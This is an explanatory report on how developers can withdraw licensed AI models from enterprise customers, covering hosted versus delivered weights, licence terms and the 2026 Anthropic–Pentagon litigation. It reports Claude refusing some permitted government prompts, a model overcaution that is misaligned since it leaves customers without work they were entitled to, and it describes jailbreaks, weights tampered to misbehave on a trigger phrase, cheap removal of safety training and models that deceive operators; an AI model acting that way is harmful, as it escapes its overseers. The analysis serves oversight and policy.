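# Withdrawing an AI model from enterprise customers: licence terms, technical means and recall clauses

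## What it means to withdraw a licensed model

Most companies and government agencies that use artificial intelligence license a model from a developer instead of training their own. Developers include OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Customers build the model into work such as customer service, checking insurance claims and writing software. The licence is a contract that lets the customer use the model on stated terms while the developer keeps ownership. Sometimes the developer wants to end that use, usually because a newer model has come out and the developer needs the computers that run the old one. More rarely, someone has found that the model is unsafe, and the developer has to stop customers from using it even though they have already built it into their products. Withdrawal here means ending customers' use of a model by any route.

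### Weights, copies and derivatives

A model of this kind consists mainly of numbers called weights, often many billions of them. During training, a program runs the model on examples and gradually adjusts the weights to improve the output. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on releasing weights to the public, says they "capture what the model has learned". Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model. A checkpoint is a fixed, saved version of the weights. Developers often put a date in the name of a released version, as in claude-opus-4-5-20251101, so that a customer can ask for the exact version it tested.

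Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, such as an insurer's past claims, to make it better at one job. The new set of weights is a new model, a derivative of the old one. Engineers also make derivatives by merging the weights of two models or by training a new model on an older one's answers.

How a developer can withdraw a model depends largely on who holds the weights. A hosted copy runs on computers that the developer or a cloud company operates. The customer sends requests and receives answers over a network, but has no access to the weights. A delivered copy has its weights on computers that the customer or its contractor controls. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a developer can do while it hosts a model: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, spot odd activity, investigate abuse, update safeguards,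 cut off a user, and discontinue the model. Once someone downloads the weights, the developer loses all of these powers over that copy.

Toh and Jain are discussing weights that anyone can download. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), a paper on testing models for leaks of personal data, says that weights shared with a known partner cannot be withdrawn either. That is fair as a statement about files, since a copy stays where it is until someone deletes it. But a business licence adds a named customer and a contract, so the developer at least knows whom to ask to delete the copy. Even when the developer hosts the model, closing the service does not take back the answers it has already given, as the same paper points out.

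### Four words for the end of use

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Deprecation | The announcement that a model will shut down on a stated date | A bank writes to say that a branch will close in June |
| Retirement | The planned end of service on that date | The branch closes in June |
| Suspension | A stop to use that may be temporary | A city shuts a bridge while engineers inspect a crack |
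| Recall | Withdrawal of copies already in customers' hands because of a defect or danger | A carmaker calls cars back to replace faulty airbags |

AI providers routinely deprecate and retire models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* describes a deprecated model as one that still works but has a retirement date and a recommended replacement. Requests to a retired model fail. Anthropic deprecated Claude Opus 4.5 on 23 November 2026, with retirement due on 22 January 2027. It retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, two months after deprecating it. OpenAI calls the last stage "shutdown" and promises at least six months' notice for its generally available models, "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline", so a model withdrawn for safety reasons may come with less notice than a planned retirement.

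People use these terms more loosely outside such pages. When Anthropic switched off its hosted model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 on a US government order, Anthropic's statement used the phrase "recalling a commercial model". In the terms above this was a suspension, and it ended on 1 July. Under *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, "recall" includes disabling a system that organisations already use, which could cover a hosted one, while "withdrawal" means only keeping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. The Act's sense of "withdrawal" is much narrower than the one used here, so anyone drafting a contract for European customers needs to say which sense applies.

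### What "found unsafe" may cover

A model can turn out to be dangerous after release even though its developer tested it beforehand. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a guide to incident response for developers that control access to their models, gives two reasons. Testing misses things, partly because some faults appear only when a model interacts with real users and other systems. People also keep finding ways to get more out of a model after release, for instance by connecting it to tools or letting it work through long tasks alone, so it can become more dangerous without any change to its weights.

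The finding may be that the model has a dangerous capability, such as giving real help in designing a pathogen, or that users can bypass its safeguards, which is known as jailbreaking. In the Fable 5 case, Amazon researchers prompted the model into identifying software vulnerabilities and, once, into writing code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic answered that weaker models on the market could do the same, so the parties disagreed about whether the bypass made the model unsafe.

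A model can also behave harmfully when the user is not trying to cause harm. O'Brien and colleagues cite two early cases: Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours for toxic output, and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days for making things up. Their most extreme example is a model that deceives its operators or seeks power. Finally, someone may have tampered with the weights, for example by training the model to misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears. Ordinary testing can easily miss this because the model behaves normally without the phrase.

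### Repair or withdrawal

Many of these findings do not require a withdrawal. O'Brien and colleagues list several lesser measures before shutdown: blocking particular users, capping the number of requests, filtering the output or removing a feature, and forbidding high-stakes uses. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on models in use, describes a similar escalation for hosting platforms, starting with slowing requests, then suspending one customer, deprecating one version and finally terminating the whole platform.

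The two most common repairs are a new filter and a patched version of the model. The filter is often a classifier, a smaller AI system that reads requests and answers and blocks those that look harmful. Fable 5 came back with a new classifier and needed no change to its weights. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model. It also raises more false alarms during routine coding.

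A patched version has new weights, and how much it fixes depends on the method. O'Brien and colleagues note that training on human ratings of answers, a standard technique, steers a model away from dangerous output without removing the underlying ability. The obvious patch for tampered weights is an earlier checkpoint, if the developer has one and can tell that it is clean. Where a model has shown that it can cause a catastrophe, O'Brien and colleagues want an "extremely high bar" for redeploying it, and permanent decommissioning if no fix is good enough.

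These measures work best on hosted copies. A host can roll out a fix to everyone at once, whereas a developer that has published its weights cannot guarantee that users will adopt an update, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes. A filter is a separate program that runs alongside the weights, and whoever controls the computer can leave it off, so it helps only where the developer or a willing customer runs it.

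Most business customers will be willing to cooperate with a withdrawal, since they have a contract and a reputation to protect and rarely want a dangerous model in their products. But even a willing customer can leave some of the risk in place. In one experiment that Toh and Jain review, a team deliberately undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. In another, a team found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the examples are harmless. The second result is more relevant to an honest customer, who may install the patched version, fine-tune it on its own documents and undo part of the repair without noticing. The old weights also stay on the customer's disks until someone deletes them.

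### Right, means and knowledge

When a model can't be adequately repaired, withdrawing it requires a legal right to end the customer's use, a technical means of stopping the copy, and knowledge of where the copies and their derivatives are. O'Brien and colleagues recommend much the same preparation. They want developers to keep control of access, even when a partner company holds the weights, and to set out in customers' contracts the measures they might take. They also want developers to record who uses the model and how they access it, who has a full copy, and where each copy runs.

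A hypothetical insurer licenses a model to read claims. It runs one copy in its own data centre, and a contractor has fine-tuned a second for motor claims. The model's developer later learns that someone tampered with the weights before delivery, so that the model approves any claim containing a certain phrase.

Suppose the developer knows where both copies are and can disable them remotely, but the licence has two years to run and allows early termination only if the insurer stops paying. If the developer disables the copies anyway, it breaks the contract and the insurer can sue. The developer's lawyers tell it to negotiate, and the false claims go through during the negotiations.

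If the developer has a contractual right to stop use at once, but both copies are on machines with no connection to outside networks, the developer can only write a letter. The copies run until someone on site deletes them, and the insurer would rather wait until it has closed the quarter's accounts.

Or suppose the developer has both the right to withdraw the model and the remote switch, and the insurer cooperates the same afternoon, but nobody told the developer about the contractor's version. That version has another name and appears on no list, so it keeps approving every claim that contains the phrase.

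For a hosted copy, the developer needs little extra effort to get the means and the knowledge. It can refuse requests, and its own logs show who has been sending them. Anthropic, for example, emails customers who are actively using a model before retiring it. For delivered copies, the knowledge may be the hardest of the three to get. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, concludes that if weights had gone only to a limited group, verifying that nobody had copied them further would be "extremely difficult".

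Some evidence suggests that the right to stop an AI system and the means to stop it can be missing separately in practice. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, had two language models classify about 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm and kept 1,213 for analysis. In roughly 80% of them, nobody stopped the system. Perez then looked at cases where a stop had been possible. Where the harm came from information or had economic or social effects, as with deepfakes, fraud or biased risk scores, somebody usually had a practical way to intervene but no clear authority to use it. With vehicles, robots and systems that act on their own, the capacity to stop was mostly missing. The incidents cover AI harm of every kind, so the percentages are weak evidence about licensed models, but the distinction between missing authority and missing capacity is still useful.

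### Speed against continuity

Developers may need to stop a model quickly because automated systems can do damage quickly. O'Brien and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault. The people at risk from a dangerous model may also have no contract with anyone involved. If attackers are using the model against a hospital, a notice period in another company's licence does not help the hospital. A developer in that position will want to withdraw the model before the evidence is complete and explain the decision later.

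Customers have good reasons to resist a withdrawal. A sudden shutdown can break the products they have built on the model, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries it could cause deaths or serious economic harm. Notice periods give customers time to test a replacement, but Fable 5's customers got no notice. The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 in the afternoon, and the company announced the shutdown that day. Tay and Galactica were easier to withdraw because hardly anyone depended on them yet.

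Customers also want proof that a safety withdrawal is justified, because they can seldom check a safety finding themselves. Developers have commercial reasons to retire old models, so a customer may wonder whether a safety notice is really meant to free up computers. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and asked for a process "grounded in technical facts". An enterprise customer could ask the same of Anthropic, but a full account of a jailbreak is also a set of instructions for using it.

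Developers may also err towards delay. They lose revenue and reputation when they withdraw a model, and less careful competitors may pick up the customers. Perez argues that any system for stopping AI must weigh both the risk of stopping too little and the risk of stopping too much. To reduce both risks, O'Brien and colleagues suggest a low threshold for mild measures such as filtering and a high one for shutdown. They also suggest that customers in critical work agree on a fallback beforehand, perhaps an older model, ordinary software or human staff. These customers might keep their access while others lose it, but exempting them is not always safe. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical scenarios, the developer decides against it because attackers could break into the exempt accounts.

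## Where the copies run and who can stop them

A developer that may have to withdraw a model should first list its copies and sort them by who controls the computers they run on. One model can run in several kinds of place at once. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude through its own service and through cloud companies, and has supplied a version for the Pentagon's classified systems. It can switch off a model on its own service in an evening, but it told two courts in 2026 that it could not switch off the Pentagon's copy.

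Six arrangements cover most of the ways customers run a model. The speeds are inferences from how each arrangement works, not vendors' promises.

| Where the copy runs | Who holds the weights | Who can stop it | Likely speed | What the developer can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Developer | Developer | Minutes to hours | Accounts, requests and answers, within its privacy terms |
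| Cloud platform | Usually the cloud company | Usually the cloud company, at the developer's request | Hours to days | Usually totals of use, without the content |
| Dedicated capacity in a customer's cloud account | Cloud company or customer | Whoever administers the machines | Hours to weeks | Totals of use, or nothing |
| Connected on-premise system | Customer | Customer, and the developer if it built in a remote control | Minutes with a remote control, otherwise days to weeks | Whatever the software reports back |
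| Air-gapped system | Customer or its contractor | People with access to the system | Days to months | Nothing |
| Openly downloadable weights | Anyone who downloaded them | Each holder, for its own copy | No complete stop | Download counts at most |

### Copies that the developer or a cloud company hosts

A developer can shut off a model on its own service quickly and without anyone's help. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on the same day as the order, and Masnick (2026) reports that it shut off Mythos 5, a more restricted model, at the same time. Anthropic presumably spent much of the time between the order and the shutdown reading the order and deciding what to do.

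A developer that offers a model through a cloud platform usually gives a copy to the cloud company, which runs it for its own customers. Amazon set up its platform, Bedrock, so that model developers cannot log in to the accounts where their models run or read customers' prompts. A developer that wants to stop a model there has to ask Amazon. This should be quick if the two companies have agreed on it beforehand, but the developer may also need Amazon's records to find out which customers to warn.

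Models offered on the same platform can run on different companies' computers. Microsoft Foundry offers OpenAI's models, which Microsoft runs on its own Azure computers. When Microsoft added Claude to Foundry in November 2025, Claude ran on Anthropic's infrastructure, while Microsoft handled access and billing. Anthropic could therefore stop Claude in Foundry by itself, but OpenAI would have needed Microsoft to act. On Google Cloud, Google develops and hosts the Gemini models but only hosts Claude. A developer's list of where its model runs therefore needs to record who operates the computers as well as whose website the customer uses.

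Large customers often pay for computing capacity that they share with nobody else, but this does not always give them more control over the model. A customer that buys provisioned throughput (a reserved amount of processing) on Bedrock still sends its requests to a copy that Amazon hosts. By contrast, Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells mainly to businesses, offers to install a model in a customer's virtual private cloud, a closed-off part of a cloud company's network that the customer's own staff administer. Cohere does not see the prompts there, and the customer decides when the software runs. For the purposes of a withdrawal, this is a delivered copy, even though the cloud company owns the hardware.

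### Copies that the customer runs

An on-premise system runs in the customer's own building or in a data centre the customer rents. Google sells Gemini in this form through Google Distributed Cloud, a package of hardware and software. One version stays connected to Google, and the other is air-gapped. Cohere and the French developer Mistral also license models for customers to run on their own servers.

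A developer can use a network connection to stop a copy only if the software is built to allow it. A connected copy might report usage, fetch updates or check for a valid licence, and a developer that had built in a licence check could stop the copy within minutes. Without one, the developer has to ask the customer to stop running the copy and wait for them to comply. Because customers can also disconnect the copy from the network, some vendors encrypt the weights or use licence leases, which are permissions to run that expire unless the developer renews them.

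The developer cannot receive data from an air-gapped copy or send anything to it, so someone has to bring each new version in through the customer's security checks. If the customer has hired a contractor to run the machines, the developer might have to ask a company with which it has no contract to stop the model.

Mistral publishes the weights of some of its models for anyone to download. Removing the files would only stop new downloads from that page. Downloaded copies still belong on the list because a business customer may be running one alongside a licensed model, and a notice about the licensed model will not cover the downloaded one.

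### Claude in the Pentagon's classified systems

Courts have closely examined one delivered copy because Anthropic and the US government spent much of 2026 arguing over who controlled it. The fullest account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Since March 2025, the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, had been using Claude Gov, a set of Claude models for national security work that it got through Anthropic's partner companies.

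Anthropic's terms ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, and gave its final refusal on 26 February 2026. The next day Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, announced that he would label the company a "supply chain risk", which shuts a supplier out of defence work. He then issued the label under two statutes. Anthropic challenged one designation before Judge Lin in California and the other in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

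The government's case rested largely on a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who argued that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also argued that Claude might "drift", or get worse, as Anthropic added new data, and that the Pentagon would be running a black box with possible hidden biases and backdoors.

An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad, and Michael wrote that this had raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. According to the news site Bot Mutiny's account of the later appeal ruling, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic put the episode down to a misunderstanding.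 Lin's order records as undisputed that chief executive Dario Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use of Claude.

Anthropic told both courts that it had no means of doing what Michael feared. Lin accepted this in March, when she temporarily blocked the designation before her. The law firm Jones Walker quotes her finding that Anthropic "has no ability to access, alter, or shut down the deployed model". In April the company told the D.C. Circuit that it loses all access once the Pentagon deploys Claude and that no "kill switch" exists, as Miller and Swift (2026) report in *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*.

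According to the evidence before Lin, Anthropic supplies the model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor, and its part in the deployment ends there. The installed weights do not change on their own, and Anthropic cannot patch them as a software company patches a program. To change Claude's behaviour, it has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one. Cloud companies and the Pentagon test the new model before anyone approves it for use. Anthropic answers their questions but neither runs nor supervises the tests.

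Anthropic's view of the system is just as limited, and it cannot read the Pentagon's prompts. A monitoring program gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the program cannot interfere with the model. The ban on the two uses is only a contract term. Anthropic cannot enforce it by technical means and would have no direct way of knowing if someone broke it.

The government never rebutted this evidence, although it had good reason to try. But the evidence covers only one arrangement, and a vendor that runs its own update server or sends its own engineers to the site might have more control over the model.

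Only the Pentagon and its contractors could stop this copy. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Some civilian agencies moved much faster. The Office of Personnel Management, which handles the government's human resources, blocked Claude immediately, and leaders at the Department of Homeland Security told staff to set up firewall blocks, which are enough when staff reach a model over a network. The Pentagon's longer deadline covered contracts and suppliers as well as software, so it doesn't show how long it takes to delete a model, but it does suggest how deeply a customer can build one into its work.

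### Two rulings

On 27 August 2026 Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. By then the government had backed away from the idea that Anthropic had backdoor access and had conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic to keep its models sound, given the company's hostile tone in the press.

Lin held that this was unlawful punishment for criticism. Section 3252 of the US military code, the statute before her, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she found that Anthropic did not fit the definition. She also noted that the government's record included no technical means by which Anthropic could disable Claude, and no explanation of why the Pentagon's own tests would miss hidden biases. The government's conduct also counted against it, because on 4 March,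 the day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about their draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

The D.C. Circuit was considering a different statute, a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains that defines risk more broadly. In April it asked both sides whether Anthropic could affect its models "before or after the models, or updates to them, are delivered". That question covers more than the kill switch, because it includes everything the developer does before the customer receives a version.

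The court ruled two to one against Anthropic on 25 September, in an opinion written by Judge Gregory Katsas and joined by Judge Neomi Rao. Bot Mutiny explains that the court read the 2018 law as covering the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. The judges were willing to assume that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

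The majority answered the lack of a kill switch by pointing to later versions of Claude. It reasoned that the Pentagon will need new versions because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", and that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains one. The Pentagon would therefore still depend on Anthropic's choices even if Anthropic had no access to installed copies. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's conclusion that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design".

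The majority also worried about refusals. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

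In California the government had relied on a similar incident from 2025, when Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem, so the incident is weak evidence about the classified copies. It does show that a customer can lose a function because of how the developer trained the model, even if no one switches anything off.

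Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded that "manipulate", which appears in the statute alongside terms such as "sabotage", covers only deliberate subversion and deceit. Anthropic had been open about its restrictions and written them into its contracts. Henderson warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Her reading fits the statute's list of verbs better, though the majority's reflects the practical worry of a military customer, who loses the function whether or not the supplier meant harm. That worry does not by itself justify so severe a remedy. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own contractors and negotiate its own terms, but objected to the use of a law aimed at saboteurs. Its lawyer made the same point at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg's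 *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), saying that the government can just not buy a model that does not meet its needs. The majority replied that Hegseth was entitled to a clean break, without a slow inquiry into every contractor's use of Claude.

Neither ruling is likely to be final. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in November (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thinks the full court will probably take it, since it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.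 Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). In the meantime, the D.C. designation stands. Axios expected the government to appeal Lin's ruling as well (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*).

### Old copies and new versions

The two courts disagreed much more about the designation than about the technology. The D.C. majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under her narrower statute, and it upheld the designation without finding that Anthropic had a kill switch. Together, the rulings describe a developer that cannot reach an installed copy but decides what the next version will be like and whether to offer one. If an installed copy refuses a task, that results from training Anthropic finished before delivery, not from a decision anyone at the company makes at the time.

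The majority was right that a customer like the Pentagon can't stay on one version for long while models improve so quickly. But control over new versions gives Anthropic less power than the phrase "trapped in amber" suggests, because the Pentagon tests each version and can reject it. Anthropic could use an update to disable Claude only if the tests missed the harmful behaviour, which is possible if the trigger is hidden. Lin found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would try this.

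Control over new versions is of limited use to a developer that wants to withdraw a dangerous model. The developer can offer a repaired version, which a careful customer will test before installing. It can also refuse to supply anything newer until the customer deletes the old copy. Both take weeks or months, and the refusal works only on a customer who wants the upgrade. An insurer whose claims model works may be content to run it for years. In an emergency, the developer has to persuade whoever has access to the machines to stop the model, so it needs to know in advance who that is.

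The D.C. ruling also gives developers a reason to avoid keeping more control. Anthropic's best factual argument was that it could not stop Claude. If motive is irrelevant, a remote off switch installed purely for safety would seem to fit the majority's definition more plainly than anything Anthropic had. A company that sells to the Pentagon might therefore avoid building the one feature that would let it recall a delivered model quickly.

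Some of the Pentagon's supporters would welcome that. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the D.C. case. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer argues that a company embedded in military systems cannot also reserve "a private veto over lawful operations". The argument is strongest against a supplier that wants to choose which missions its model serves, and weaker against one that has found a fault in the weights, since an army has no use for a model that fails in combat. But a switch that can disable a faulty model can also disable a working one to block a mission, and the customer can rely only on the developer's word and the contract for how the switch will be used.

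## What current licences let a developer take back

A developer can lawfully end a customer's use of a model only for reasons the contract allows. These are usually a breach by the customer, expiry of the licence, a legal requirement to stop, or a security risk. A developer that finds its own model unsafe would want that finding to count as a reason too, but the standard business terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not list it. Some large customers may have agreed to it in private contracts, but those are seldom public.

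The omission matters much more for weights on a customer's own machines than for a hosted model. The developer usually has other ways to stop offering a hosted model, but the licence may be its only remaining way to withdraw weights that a customer already holds.

### Terms for hosted models

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* let it suspend a customer's access if the customer breaks the usage rules, the law forbids Anthropic to provide the service, one of Anthropic's own suppliers cuts it off, or there is "a risk to or attack on any of the Services". Anthropic can also suspend access if the service becomes much more expensive to provide, but the terms have no equivalent wording for a model that turns out to be dangerous. The terms date from June 2025, and *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, a page by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, shows the same version in October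 2026.

"Risk to the Services" might cover some unsafe models, such as one whose weights someone has tampered with, because the tampering compromises the service itself. The phrase fits badly if the model can help someone design a pathogen, because the service is then the source of the risk. Anthropic did not need a broad reading of the phrase when it suspended Fable 5, because a government order falls under the legal trigger.

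Anthropic can also end the whole contract for any reason on 30 days' notice, but the customer would then lose every Claude model, not just the faulty one.

OpenAI has less freedom to end a contract under its Services Agreement (1 May 2025 version). It can terminate if the customer commits a serious breach and does not fix it within 30 days, or if the customer becomes insolvent or closes down. It can suspend access more quickly in a "Security Emergency", which covers many kinds of harm, including harm to outsiders, but only if the harm comes from use of the service by that customer or its users. A hospital that uses a model to draft discharge letters isn't causing an emergency, even if criminals elsewhere are using the same model to write malware. OpenAI also agrees to help restore access once the customer has resolved the problem, but the customer cannot resolve a problem in the model's weights.

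OpenAI's *Business Terms*, an older contract that the Services Agreement appears to have replaced, came closer to providing the missing trigger. They let OpenAI suspend or terminate access to prevent a "credible risk of harm" to itself, the service or any third party, whoever was causing it. The newer definition reasonably protects customers from losing access over somebody else's behaviour, but it also removed the wording that would have best covered a dangerous model.

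Google's general cloud terms of October 2025 (Google, 2025) allow immediate suspension to protect the service, Google's infrastructure, other customers or those customers' users. They do not mention protecting people who are neither customers nor their users. Under a separate clause, Google must give 12 months' notice before it discontinues a service without a similar replacement. Google can skip the notice to comply with the law, to address "a material security risk", or to avoid a substantial economic or technical burden. A hidden backdoor in a model's weights would probably count as a security risk, but it is less clear whether a model's skill in chemistry would.

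Google has revised these terms several times since. Its log for the first half of 2026 lists changes to billing and product names in the main agreement, but none to the suspension or discontinuation terms. In September, ConductAtlas (2026) detected an update that added powers based on the customer's conduct. The update lets Google suspend a customer it reasonably thinks may not pay, and terminate immediately for a breach that cannot be fixed.

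A developer that uses Gemini through Google AI Studio, a separate service for programmers, gets weaker promises. ConductAtlas quotes terms under which Google "may suspend or stop a service altogether", with reasonable notice where possible. A customer's rights to the same model can therefore be quite different depending on which Google service it signed up for.

Microsoft's terms for its online services have long included a 12-month notice rule similar to Google's, with exceptions for security, legal and performance reasons. Amazon's standard cloud agreement has long let it suspend a customer whose use poses a security risk to Amazon's services or to any third party. Like OpenAI's trigger, Amazon's depends on what the customer is doing.

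These terms also affect customers who use another company's model through a cloud platform. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, a customer that uses Claude on Amazon's or Google's platform must also follow the platform provider's agreements, and Anthropic takes no responsibility for changes to the platform. A withdrawal there may depend on what both the cloud company and Anthropic have promised the customer.

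The same document covers "trusted access" programmes, which give approved customers models or features not on general sale. Anthropic may end a programme, or one customer's place in it, "with notice, if any", as the programme's own terms specify. A developer that offers its most dangerous capabilities only through such a programme can therefore keep the most discretion over the models it is most likely to need to withdraw. Anthropic can also designate "Covered Models", for which it may keep and review customers' prompts even if it has otherwise agreed not to retain them. Reviewing prompts makes it easier to discover that a model is unsafe, but the designation gives Anthropic no additional right to withdraw the model.

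### Who pays when a hosted model goes

The missing trigger is unlikely to stop a developer from taking a dangerous hosted model offline, because these contracts are for a service and the standard terms do not promise that any particular model will stay available. The developer can remove one model and keep the rest running. How much warning customers get depends mostly on separate retirement policies.

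OpenAI's contract lets it update its service. If an update materially reduces what the service can do, the customer has five business days from OpenAI's notice to decide to leave, and leaving takes another 30 days. On a literal reading, the customer would still owe the rest of any minimum spend it had committed to, because the agreement waives that debt only when the customer terminates "for cause".

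Anthropic accepts no liability for losses from a suspension that its terms allow. For other claims, both Anthropic and OpenAI exclude lost profits in most cases and limit most damages to what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. A developer that withdraws a hosted model without a clear right to do so may therefore owe little more than a year's fees. However, OpenAI's limits do not apply to wilful misconduct, and a customer could argue that deliberately switching off a working model qualifies.

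Developers can also change the terms. Anthropic can update its standard terms on 30 days' notice, so it could add a safety trigger for most of its hosted customers within about a month. OpenAI's changes generally don't affect an order form that both sides signed before OpenAI notified the customer, so it might have to wait for those contracts to renew.

### Software and weights on the customer's machines

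The broadest right to take something back is in a clause that OpenAI added on 2 June 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Licensed Materials Termination and Deletion Obligation*. The clause covers "Licensed Materials", meaning things that a customer downloads from OpenAI and installs on its own machines or in its private cloud. Under the 13 November version of OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), the licence for these materials ends when the contract does "or upon written notice to Customer". The customer must then permanently delete every copy.

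OpenAI does not have to give a reason, wait 30 days or show that the customer did anything wrong. If the clause applied to a delivered model, OpenAI could invoke it with a letter, with or without claiming that the model was unsafe.

It isn't clear that the clause applies to models. It lists software, packages, code, containers and other modules, delivered as code, "data, and/or other works". Weights are data, so they could fit, but the clause doesn't mention them. It also allows customers to use the materials only with OpenAI's services or to connect to them. This suggests that the clause is about connecting software, such as a program that links a customer's own computers to ChatGPT, rather than a model that runs by itself.

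Any extra rights under an open-source licence also override this clause for the component that carries the licence. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025 under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence, so it could not use the clause to demand their return. A large customer can negotiate a different rule, because a signed order form overrides the service terms. The clause does not require proof of deletion. ConductAtlas suggests that customers keep an inventory of their copies and get written confirmation from their IT staff, and warns that backups may hold forgotten copies.

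Google's terms for the air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud require customers that run the system themselves to install each new software release within 30 days of Google's notice. Google normally gives a year's warning before it stops maintaining a piece of software, but to deal with a material security risk it can drop support for a version sooner and require customers to upgrade. A developer could use such a duty to replace a faulty model with a repaired one without showing that the customer had broken any term.

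Google lets customers keep a reasonable number of backup copies and requires them to delete everything only when the subscription ends. A customer could therefore install a repaired release on time and still have the faulty one in its archive.

Google's warranty goes further. Google promises that for a year after delivery the software will work broadly as its documentation describes. If it does not, and Google decides that repairing or replacing it would not be commercially reasonable, Google can notify the customer, who must stop using the software immediately. Google then refunds or credits what the customer has prepaid for it. This is close to an ordinary product recall, but it protects the customer from software that fails to do its job. It might apply to a model that approves fraudulent insurance claims, but probably not to one that gives out dangerous chemistry information, since that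 model could still work as documented.

These software clauses mostly do not cover Gemini itself. On the air-gapped system, Google offers the generative models in its agent platform only where Google operates the installation. The customer sends requests through an interface and may not download any part of a model, and under the terms Google does not license the model to the customer. Because Google runs the system, it largely avoids having to recover licensed copies. However, a fine-tuned Google model that the customer is allowed to export counts as software, so the upgrade duty and the warranty would apply to it.

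Google also requires customers to give access to its models only to staff who need it, keep access logs, and track who has custody of the storage media. If a customer fails to do so, Google can immediately end that customer's use of the models. The records would be useful in any withdrawal, even one without a breach, since they should show where the copies are.

Companies that deliver weights to business customers, such as Mistral, Cohere and Stability AI, usually negotiate terms with each customer. A developer can ask for a safety trigger, and the customer can refuse or demand a refund in return. Without such a trigger, the developer may have to wait until the licence expires before it can demand that the customer stop using the model. If a one-year licence starts on 1 January and the developer discovers a fault on 1 April, that wait is nine months. Quarterly renewals would cut the longest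 wait to about three months, but a customer that has built its products around the model will not want to renegotiate every quarter.

### Published weights

Many businesses run models whose weights anyone can download. The developer has usually never dealt with these businesses, and the licence that comes with the files is the only agreement between them.

Meta's licence for its Llama models is typical of those that let the developer keep some control. ConductAtlas' *License Termination* quotes the clause, under which Meta may terminate the licence if the user is "in breach of any term or condition", and the user must then delete the model and stop using it. ConductAtlas notes that the clause gives no time to correct the breach, which is harsh on careless users. The clause does not let Meta withdraw the model from a user who complies with the licence.

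Stability AI says safety is one reason it can revoke the free Community License for its models. ConductAtlas' *Revocability of Community License* quotes the company's explanation that it could not otherwise "promote the safe use of our technology". But Stability AI can revoke the licence only if the user violates its terms, so the explanation concerns unsafe behaviour by the user rather than a fault in the model.

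Google's terms for earlier versions of Gemma, its family of downloadable models, reserved a right to restrict, "remotely or otherwise", any use that Google reasonably believed broke the agreement. This right did not give Google a technical way to reach a copy stored on someone else's computer. Google released Gemma 4 in April 2026 under Apache 2.0, which has no such clause.

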